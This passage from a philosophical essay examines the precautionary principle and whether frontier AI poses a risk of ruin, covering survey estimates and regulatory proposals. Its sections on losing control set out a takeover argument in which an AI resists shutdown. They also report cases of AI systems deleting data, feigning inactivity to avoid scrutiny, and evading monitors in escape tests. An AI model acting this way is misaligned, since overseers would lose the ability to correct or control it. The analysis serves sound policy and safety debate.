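The simplest solution seems to be a *de minimis* threshold, a probability below which a risk is ignored. We have seen that many risks below the threshold can add up to one above it. A single risk can also be divided into parts that each fall below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that some engineered disease kills everyone is 1 in 1,000. If officials list 100 possible diseases, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, they would ignore every disease on the list, even though the total risk is ten times the threshold.

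Beckstead and Thomas describe a repair they call tail discounting. We rank all outcomes from worst to best and ignore those at each end, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties, rather than ignoring outcomes one at a time. All the ways of dying out are equally bad or nearly equally bad, so they sit together at one end of the ranking, however finely anyone divides them.

But even with tail discounting, a tiny reduction in extinction risk can still outweigh the medicine. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, most of that risk lies outside the part we ignore, so a reduction of 1 in 100 million counts in full. Tarsney notes that if the risk is 50 per cent, someone who discounts the tails and then maximises expected value is exactly as fanatical about reducing it as someone who discounts nothing. Once the total risk falls below 1 in 10,000, reducing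 it further suddenly counts for almost nothing, even if it would be easy.

Stefánsson says a threshold could avoid conflicts between separate decisions and the whole package if it varied enough from case to case. But he doubts that such a rule could be coherent and useful in practice without being ad hoc.

### Limits on value

An upper limit on the future's value solves the problem of the double-or-nothing bets. If the future we now expect has more than 51 per cent of the greatest possible value, no prize can justify a 49 per cent chance of losing it.

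Tarsney shows that such a limit can, surprisingly, make someone more fanatical about small reductions in the risk of extinction. Near the limit, even large benefits add almost nothing. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000, and survival is worth 1,000 units more than extinction because the future would be nearly as good as possible. Helping people alive today is worth 10 units if humanity soon dies out, but only 0.001 if it survives. The help is worth about 0.011 units on average, while cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 80,000 is worth 0.0125. The tiny cut is worth more, mainly because humanity will probably survive and have a very good future, to which the help would add little.

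Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that there is a limit to how bad things can be, because each further year of misery doesn't seem less bad than the one before. This is less of a problem for extinction, where the loss is mostly that of a good future. But that loss is limited only if there is a limit to how good the future could have been.

One gentler way to make additional lives count for less is to value humanity's future at the square root of the number of lives in it. Doubling the number of lives then raises the value by only 41 per cent, so a 51 per cent chance of doubling it is worth 0.51 × 1.41, or about 0.72 of what we already have, and we refuse the bet. If 10 trillion people are still to live, saving a million more is worth about five times as much as reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, so we also keep the medicine.

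This theory gives the moderate answer in both cases, but its answer about the medicine changes if there will be more than roughly 50 trillion future people, because the tiny reduction in risk is then worth more than the million lives. The theory is also reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, since a large enough prize can justify a gamble at any odds, however poor. A regulator who uses it can avoid fanaticism in ordinary decisions but must accept fanaticism when the stakes are large enough.

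### Asking for evidence

A plausibility requirement deals well with Manson's objection. If regulators consider only threats with some scientific support, they can disregard the mugger and the vengeful god. They may also be able to disregard the story in which clean energy leads to nuclear winter, if nobody can support its steps.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik considers a threat more plausible if the hypothesis behind it is coherent and simple, if it explains a lot, or if similar things have happened before. But he stresses that we might accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost impossible. The same article describes an argument that the probability of a very severe harm hardly matters once the harm is scientifically plausible.

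A plausibility requirement excludes baseless threats but still admits unlikely ones. Astronomers understand how an asteroid could cause a mass extinction, so the threat passes any reasonable test of plausibility, even if the chance of one hitting us this century is extremely small. If avoiding ruin has lexical priority, we would still have to spend without limit on reducing that chance. The requirement also doesn't help when there is good evidence that both acting and not acting risk ruin, as with the technology that would end a standing risk.

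A defender of precaution therefore probably needs both plausibility requirements and limits on value. She can use evidence to decide which threats to consider, and then compare their total probability under each option. To keep the medicine, she also has to treat extinction as a finite loss, however enormous. But then a large enough benefit can justify some risk of ruin, which the ruin-restricted principle denies.

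### When extinction is not the worst outcome

All this assumes that survival is better than extinction. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew questions this in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (2024). A long future might contain enormous happiness or enormous misery. If the misery could be bad enough, someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer that humanity die out.

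Some invented figures illustrate his argument under Buchak's rule. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a good future 100 and a terrible one −500, and that humanity, if it survives, has a 10 per cent chance of a terrible future. The expected value of survival is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so someone who maximises expected value wants humanity to survive. The cautious person in Buchak's theory starts with the worst outcome, −500, and adds the possible improvement of 600 multiplied by the square of its probability, 0.9. She values survival at −500 + 600 × 0.81 = −14, so she prefers extinction.

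In practice, our choices change the chance that humanity survives without making survival or extinction certain. With these figures, whether a small increase in that chance is good by her standards depends on where it starts. Raising it from 50 to 51 per cent makes things slightly worse, because it also makes the terrible future more likely, but raising it from 90 to 91 per cent makes things better. She would oppose the second increase too if the terrible future were worse or if she were more averse to risk.

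Pettigrew expects many readers to take this as a reason to reject one of the argument's assumptions. They might reject the idea that enough misery in some possible futures could make it right to give up all the others, or Buchak's claim that when we choose for other people, we should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. But the argument is awkward for defenders of precaution who rely on risk aversion, since it uses the same attitude that seemed to support them. Maximin is even less helpful to them, because it favours extinction whenever a future worse than extinction is possible, however unlikely.

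A defender of the ruin-restricted principle can reply that a terrible future from which humanity could never recover is also ruin. Bostrom counts such futures as existential catastrophes. If she minimises the total chance of ruin, she will favour survival, which in this example has a 10 per cent chance of ending in ruin, over extinction, which is certain ruin.

The reply works only if she treats all forms of ruin alike, but an endless future of misery seems much worse than an empty one. If she puts avoiding that misery ahead of avoiding extinction, and again allows no trade-offs, even a 1 in a billion chance of such a future would be a reason to choose extinction.

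## Is frontier AI a risk of ruin?

Human extinction would be ruin whatever its cause, so frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) poses a risk of ruin if it could plausibly cause extinction. Like genetic modification, AI covers too many activities to judge as a whole, so it helps to start with particular harms.

| Possible harm | Does it spread? | Could humanity recover? |
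|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a patient bad advice | No | Yes |
| A cyberattack shuts down a power grid | To some extent | Yes |
| Trading programs set off a market crash | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists use AI to design a pandemic | Yes | Probably |
| AI systems take control and keep it | Yes | No |

Forecasters think serious but recoverable harm from AI is quite likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median among superforecasters was 70 per cent, and they mostly had infrastructure failures and cyberattacks in mind. Such an event would be terrible, but ordinary risk management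 can deal with it.

A pandemic designed with AI's help might be ruinous, though that depends as much on biology as on AI. The claim that AI is itself a risk of ruin rests mainly on the last row.

### How people could lose control

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies will build AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything that gives people power, such as science, hacking and persuasion.
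2. At least one of these systems will pursue goals that its developers didn't intend. (A "goal" here is just an outcome the system reliably steers towards, so the system need not be conscious.)
3. Almost any goal gives such a system a reason to stop people from switching it off or altering it.
4. Because it is more capable than they are, it will succeed.
5. Nobody can then regain control, and people die out or live on whatever terms the system's goals leave them.

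If all five steps are right, frontier AI meets both tests for ruin. Software can copy itself through networks, so the harm would be systemic, and the last step describes an absorbing barrier. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

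The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi rejects the first step, at least for this decade. She says that predictions of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 are baseless because they depend on machines building smarter machines, and nobody can specify what operations that would take. Anyone who could, she argues, would already have done it. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that this argument would count against expecting almost any invention before someone had made it. Developers also don't need to specify the operations, since they train AI systems without knowing in detail what methods the training will produce.

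The pace of progress also counts against her. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a skilled human, for a model to complete it half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on largely software tasks. This pace makes the first step more plausible and leaves people less time to correct mistakes.

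For the other steps, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, looks for precedents. One AI system deleted all the data it was supposed to sort, and another learned to appear inactive to avoid researchers' scrutiny. To show what can happen to less capable species, he notes that humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to 100 to 1,000 times its historical level.

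These precedents support the second step better than the fourth. People noticed that the data was gone, which is why we know about it. Invasive species compete for food and territory because evolution shaped them to, whereas an AI system would do so only if its training led it to.

Whether a failure is reversible depends heavily on whether anyone notices it in time. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without the visible reasoning that overseers had relied on. When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. This weakens the assumption that people would catch a model trying to escape, though it isn't evidence that models would try unprompted, since these were following instructions.

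The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, is more reserved about plausibility. It concluded early in the year that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also noted that experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what would save us from AI and give four possibilities: technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, people ban it, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses their answer in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*.

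Suppose, for illustration, that each of these has a 50 per cent chance of saving us if the others fail. The chance that all four fail is then 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. Each would need about a 97 per cent chance of working to reduce that to 1 in a million. So anyone who considers ruin from AI practically impossible must be very confident in at least one of the four, or fairly confident in all of them.

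### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. Inventors may work fast, but organisations take much longer to find uses for an invention and reorganise around it, and they are slowest where a mistake could kill people. A hospital won't hand over important decisions to a system that hasn't proved reliable on less important ones. Failures should therefore appear early and in one place, while people can still fix them.

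They also doubt that intelligence alone gives a system power. People can restrict what the system can access, monitor it, and use other AI systems to defend themselves.

If this is right, most harm from AI will be local and recoverable, and the ruin-restricted principle won't apply. The argument works well for hospitals and power grids but less well for AI companies, which can start using a new model as soon as they have trained it, including to build the next one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. That doesn't show that the rest of the economy will move as fast, but a loss of control could begin inside a single company.

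Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a system's record on small tasks to predict how it will behave on large ones. We come to trust people in the same way, and we are sometimes wrong. A system, like a person, may behave well under supervision but not once it has the power to resist correction.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Even a technology that spreads slowly can do systemic harm. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the institutions people depend on until a shock makes them collapse.

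Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis. For decades banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so no failure was alarming enough to prompt stricter rules. Then the system passed a tipping point. If companies, armies and governments all come to depend on connected AI systems, they may lose resilience in the same way without anyone noticing.

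This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect early failures to serve as warnings. It also fits the definition of systemic harm very well. But it is harder to show that the harm would be irreversible, since economies recover from financial crises. The collapse would amount to ruin only if it led to something worse, such as nuclear war, or left people permanently unable to rebuild. So accumulative risk belongs in the fourth quadrant of Taleb and colleagues' table, which makes it only a candidate for ruin.

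### Is a staged release a kind of tinkering?

AI companies often release a new model in stages, first to their own staff, then to outside testers and selected customers, and finally to the public. This resembles the bottom-up tinkering that Taleb and colleagues approve of. Each stage is fairly small, the company can withdraw the model if something goes wrong, and rival companies try different approaches.

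In other ways it is what they warn against. The company trains one model and can then copy it to an enormous number of users within days. Every copy has the same flaws, like a single variety of potato planted across a whole country. A software update also spreads so quickly that a bad version has very little time to die out first. If the company also publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it can't recall the copies.

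Releasing a system in stages is a good way to find mistakes that users would notice. It protects much less against a loss of control, because a system capable of escaping might do so during training or internal testing, before the release begins. For that risk, even a careful staged release seems more like a top-down change with some testing added.

The problem of the three pesticides also arises here. Suppose that each of 50 successive AI releases has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to extinction. No single release looks very alarming, but together they carry a risk of about 5 per cent. Vredenburgh points out that a decision-maker who considers one release at a time may find that the precautionary principle favours going ahead, because the benefits are significant and the added risk is small. The threshold is probably also vague, so no release will clearly be the one that crosses it. She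 doubts that politicians will consider the releases together, given their record on climate change.

### What Taleb and his co-authors have said about AI

Taleb and his co-authors seem not to have published an analysis of AI under their principle, so we have to infer their views from scattered remarks. The fullest are in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, an interview by the podcaster Joseph Walker, apparently from 2024.

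Taleb said he didn't see why anyone should stop AI. He thought it was a stretch of the imagination to fear that robots would multiply and take over the world when a robot couldn't climb stairs. He also said that people can shut down a computer. He found it strange that some people who had missed the threat from genetically modified crops were now obsessed with AI.

Walker objected that if AI could automate AI research and make itself smarter, obstacles such as robotics would become much easier to overcome. Taleb answered, "Okay, then let's see if it can do that." If it could, he said, "Let's worry about it. Then you put constraints." He later added, "Once AI starts multiplying, let me know."

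By that standard, the question is now open. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, although people still direct the work. Taleb set no precise threshold, so it is unclear whether this would be enough for him.

His answer is also hard to reconcile with his position on crops. He wants engineered genes constrained until they are proven safe, because by the time anyone sees an ecosystem ruined, it is too late to prevent it. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a self-improving AI system. The most charitable reading is that he considers an AI takeover, like the Loch Ness monster, a danger there is no real reason to believe in. That is a judgement about computer science, on which a probabilist has no special authority.

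In the same interview, Taleb said that his principle restricts the release of modified organisms into nature but not research. This line is harder to draw for AI. Scientists can keep an engineered seed in a greenhouse while they study it, but AI companies use their models to write software and run experiments during research. If the danger is that a system escapes from the laboratory, a rule that applies only from public release would come too late to prevent it.

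OECD's *Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies* (2026) summarises a different, more recent warning from Taleb, who predicted in February that AI would cause bankruptcies among software companies and perhaps a market crash. The damage would be systemic, but people would recover from it.

His co-author Rupert Read, in *What is to be done?*, is more worried, though he thinks it very doubtful that anyone will create a genuine superintelligence. He fears "Stupid AI", which has no real understanding of the world but great and growing power. He says it could speed up disinformation, financial collapse, dangerous synthetic biology and accidental nuclear war, and could "quite easily destroy or at least massively diminish humanity". This is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, and it doesn't depend on the first step of the takeover argument.

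Two people who helped write the same principle reach nearly opposite conclusions about AI. The principle is a rule for responding to a plausible risk of ruin, but they disagree about whether AI poses one.

### What the surveys found

The most widely quoted estimate comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in 2023. In one of several versions of the extinction question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a date. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version. Their median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

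*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the researchers in this survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Tokson is therefore relying on the top of that range when he writes that a majority of experts did so.

The answers depend heavily on who is asked. Audience members at a public Harvard event on the subject answered nearly the same question beforehand, and their mean answer was 50.5 per cent. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

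The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey also covered a global catastrophe, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The experts made separate forecasts for slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. But losing a tenth of humanity would not be ruin. Participants in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament considered extinction separately, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

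| Forecasters | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

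In 2022 the experts gave a catastrophe of that size a 12 per cent chance by 2100, so they thought extinction was about a quarter as likely. The 10 per cent in the table is not an estimate of the chance of ruin.

Some people inside the companies give higher figures. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports one such estimate, made after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. Concern also extends beyond the companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could favour that policy while accepting almost any of these probabilities.

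### Are the numbers too weak to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can estimate a probability from similar past events or from a well-tested theory. Neither exists for extinction from AI, so a figure like 5 per cent is only a feeling expressed as a number. A forecaster's good record on elections and wars doesn't help much, because nobody can check whether that skill extends to predicting extinctions.

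Another reason to doubt the estimates is that participants in the 2022 tournament received a list of seven earlier ones, four of which were exactly 5 per cent, and some may have stayed close to that figure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a separate complaint from critics, that speculation about extinction distracts people from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This may be fair, but it doesn't bear on whether the estimates are right.

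Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, doubts the people who warn about AI. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a term from science fiction. In his view, many of the young employees who warn about it aren't really engineers and live in a world where such talk is common. This might explain some of the high estimates from inside the companies, but it explains the 2023 survey less well, since its respondents were AI researchers.

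Tokson replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that governments often act on risks they can't calculate precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. Tokson also objects to their starting principle, that the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", arguing that it would invalidate a huge number of existing laws.

He also argues that the estimates have a basis. A forecaster can divide the path to extinction into three steps: people build extremely capable AI, its goals conflict with ours, and it then displaces us. She can estimate the probability of each step from precedents like those above and multiply the results.

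Multiplying the probabilities is sound if each one assumes that the earlier parts have happened, but forecasters can still reach very different answers. To take invented figures, an alarmed forecaster might estimate 80, 50 and 50 per cent, which gives 20 per cent. A calmer one might estimate 30, 10 and 10 per cent, which gives 0.3 per cent. Their answers differ by a factor of nearly 70, even though both can cite the same precedents.

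Tokson's precedents are therefore better evidence that the threat is realistic than of how large it is. Gardiner's version of maximin requires no further evidence about likelihood. Tokson recommends a maximin approach, under which regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. But he leaves out Rawls's condition that people care little about what they give up, which is very hard to meet for a technology that could cure diseases.

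### Sunstein and the missing probabilities

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10 per cent, or 20, 40 or 60. He says that nobody could answer from past frequencies, and he doubts that personal probabilities would have a better basis. If he is right, AI is one of the rare cases of Knightian uncertainty.

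The surveys don't really contradict him, because people can always produce a number when someone asks for one. But the case isn't one of complete uncertainty either. Evidence about the pace of progress, or about whether monitoring works, should change anyone's estimate, and it could do so only if there was something to estimate. It seems most accurate to say that the probability lies in a wide range, perhaps from a few tenths of a per cent to more than 10 per cent. (The possible outcomes aren't fully known either. If Read is right, some of the most serious could be ones that nobody has described.)

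Sunstein's test for such cases compares how bad the worst case is with what we would lose by avoiding it. With AI, the worst case may be extinction, but he warns that eliminating the worst-case scenarios would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". For particular uses of AI, he suggests a simpler calculation. If a use costs $500 million and its benefits are somewhere between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake, even if we don't know how likely any outcome in that range is.

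That calculation doesn't work when the possible harms include extinction. He then relies on judgement, and leans towards strong precautions when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He doesn't say whether frontier AI has reached that point.

On AI, Sunstein and Taleb almost swap sides in the dispute over the precautionary principle. In his interview with Walker, Taleb complained that people like Sunstein "make you stupid for worrying about things". But Sunstein thinks strong precautions against AI may be reasonable before anyone knows the odds, while Taleb wants to see the danger first.

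### Is it Pascal's wager again?

The estimates above are too high to support the comparison critics sometimes make between worry about AI and Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake makes up for a minute probability. Nobody would call a passenger fanatical for refusing to board a plane with a 5 per cent, or 1 in 20, chance of crashing. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent amounts to about 30 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, without assuming infinite values or counting future generations.

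The philosopher Huw Price (2023) writes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks people forget this general rule when they discuss AI. Engineers and zookeepers follow it all the time, and it doesn't commit them to taking every imaginable danger seriously.

The comparison is fairer over short periods. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 1 in a million, and the experts put it at 1 in 5,000. AI has advanced a lot since then, so those figures may be too low. But someone who still accepts the superforecasters' figure has reason to be sceptical of warnings about the next few years. Even so, a 1 in a million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is more than many safety regulations prevent.

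If the critic rejects all the estimates and says that the true probability is tiny, she needs a reason to be that confident. Even if she thinks there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the 5 per cent estimate is about right, and that otherwise there is no danger, she should still put the risk at 1 in 2,000. To get down to 1 in a million, she must think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that the estimate is right. Ord and colleagues made the same point about colliders.

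She could answer that the same trick works for any number anyone announces, including the mugger's. That is true, so the estimates aren't enough on their own. They deserve some weight because there is evidence behind them, such as measured progress and observed failures of oversight, whereas the mugger offers only his word.

If she says instead that the probability is unknown, neither she nor her opponents can calculate an expected loss. Her opponents can no longer accuse her of Pascalian reasoning, but they also cannot dismiss the risk as too small to matter.

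The charge does apply to people who would keep their conclusion whatever the probability. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle obliges states to regulate AI. They note that there is no consensus on the exact probability of extinction, only general agreement that it is above zero. If any probability above zero were enough, states would also be obliged to regulate kettles, since their chance of causing extinction is not exactly zero either. The argument is much stronger if it also relies on evidence that the threat is realistic.

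The comparison with Pascal can also return when we consider how much a particular measure reduces the risk. A law that cut the risk of extinction from 5 per cent to 4.999 per cent would lower it by only 1 in 100,000, but that would still save about 80,000 expected lives among people now alive, so a government could justify the law in the ordinary way. A person who spends a career on the problem might lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion, which would save less than one expected life among the same people. To justify that career by its effect on extinction alone, she would probably have to count the vast number of people who might live in the future, and she would then face the problems with tiny probabilities that Tarsney and others describe.

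## What would precaution about frontier AI require, and what would it cost?

Proposals for precaution about frontier AI range from testing new models to banning more powerful ones for decades. They differ mainly in who must show what before development can continue, so we can sort them by the version of the precautionary principle they follow.

### Acting before the science is settled

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is closest to the weak version. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators don't have to prove first that a model of that size is dangerous, though the company doesn't have to prove that it's safe.

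As passed, the Act also required every member state to set up at least one "regulatory sandbox" by August 2026. In a sandbox, companies try out a product on a limited scale and for a limited time while a regulator watches. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) makes a theoretical case for sandboxes. The "innovation principle" comes from European industry groups, which have promoted it since 2013. In its mild form, the principle is that officials should consider how a new rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that this is compatible with the weak precautionary principle, because a sensible regulator has to consider both the risk of blocking a harmless product and the risk of allowing a harmful one.

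In the model, the regulator has an imperfect test for harm and must choose the score above which she blocks a product. The best cut-off depends on how the expected costs of the two mistakes compare:

R = (chance it is harmless × cost of wrongly blocking it) ÷ (chance it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it)

Suppose a product has a 1 in 10 chance of being harmful, and that wrongly blocking it causes a loss of 10 while wrongly allowing it causes a loss of 90. Then R is 1. If harmless products score 0 on average on the test and harmful ones score 1, with a standard deviation of 1, the best cut-off is 0.5 and the regulator should act on the test result. But if wrongly allowing the product causes a loss of 9,000, R is 0.01 and the cut-off drops to about −4.1. Only about 1 harmless product in 50,000 would score that low, so the regulator should block the product without waiting for the result.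 If R were 100, the regulator should approve it without waiting.

The worse a test is at telling harmful products from harmless ones, the less lopsided the stakes have to be to justify blocking everything. If harmful products score only 0.1 higher, an R of a half is enough. So when tests are poor, people who disagree only slightly about the stakes can reach opposite conclusions. Kaivanto expects this kind of polarisation over AI if the public stops trusting the science.

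A sandbox limits the damage a mistaken approval can do, which keeps R moderate while the regulator learns more. Kaivanto thinks this works for particular uses of AI, such as a medical device, but not for general-purpose models, which have so many possible uses that nobody could list the costs. The decision model can include the harm done by a precaution, as Sunstein wants, but it can't give avoiding ruin lexical priority because it requires every cost to be finite.

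### Safeguards until a danger is ruled out

Some precautions put part of the burden of proof on the developer without banning anything, much like Sachs's milder version of the strong principle. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which it designed for models that could substantially help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer clearly rule out that danger, as it had for earlier models, even though it hadn't established that the new model could give such help.

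The burden was conditional because when Anthropic could not rule out the danger, it tightened security and added filters against dangerous questions instead of withholding the model. Little was lost by taking these precautions. But Anthropic wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, and competitors did not have to do any of this.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law covering every frontier developer. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and admit outside testers, and the government could block a training run it considered too dangerous. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Developers would have to produce the evidence about risk, but development would continue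 unless the government stepped in, so the plan's strictness would depend on how much doubt about safety the government needed before it could act.

### Stopping until there is proof

The strong version appears in a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and most of the public firmly supports building it.

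Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out what such a ban would involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI takeover, and they presented their draft treaty at a conference in 2026. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

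| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Smaller training runs | Free |
| Owning more than 16 top-grade AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research towards more capable general AI | Banned |
| Using existing models, and making specialised ones such as self-driving cars | Allowed |

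The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act merely adds duties. By 2025, companies had already released several models that exceeded the limit.

The ban on research is the treaty's most unusual part. Scher and colleagues dislike it but think the treaty would fail without it, because better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, an unmonitored training run would match one that the treaty now bans after just over four years, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

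The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence.

This is close to the ruin-restricted principle. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, terrorism and mass unemployment, and they base their case for the treaty on the possibility of a permanent takeover. They accept that under the treaty people would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments might abuse some of their new powers.

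### The case against holding back

Opponents of precaution think it would sacrifice far more than its supporters admit. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the precautionary principle an enemy and said it would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire. He argued that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder.

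The remark about fire applies to the unrestricted strong version, which Sunstein had already shown to be unworkable, but not to a version limited to ruin, because a burning hut does not ruin humanity. The point about lost lives is much better, but it counts the deaths that precaution causes and leaves out those it might prevent. Sunstein found the same selective attention in supporters of the principle. Andreessen can leave these deaths out because he regards the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity as a confusion. He therefore disagrees with Scher and colleagues mostly about how plausible the danger is, rather than about what to do if it is real.

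The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies by default unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and society deals with any other problems as they arise. This is roughly the strong principle with the burden of proof reversed. It suits technologies whose failures are small and visible. There is also evidence that legal restrictions deter inventors. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of manufacturers' liability. But society can't recover from ruin, so whether this approach prevents it depends on what counts as a compelling case beforehand.

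David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase usually means that established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. A self-interested warning can still be correct, but large companies can afford inspectors more easily than small ones can. That is a reason to apply the rules only to the largest training runs and to keep the companies from writing them.

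Rivals who don't stop are a more serious difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A company or country that stops by itself may therefore give up a great deal for a small reduction in risk, or increase the risk if its rivals are more careless.

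This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't count against a joint halt, which every developer may prefer if each is racing only because the others are. The treaty relies on inspections because the parties wouldn't trust each other. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies make, so it is easier to check than most research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government currently wants such a treaty, and that it would become harder to enforce as chips spread and training gets cheaper.

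A badly designed pause could also do harm. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists many ways this might happen. If the pause exempts the military, AI research might move into secret weapons programmes. If it comes too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it matters. If chips keep improving during the pause, progress might be explosive once it ends. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, but the list is a good reason to judge a particular pause by its design rather than its length.

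### Can safety measures make a disaster worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, give a stranger argument against precaution. Imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. You shouldn't give it to her, because she would only fall from higher up. Their argument about AI has the same form:

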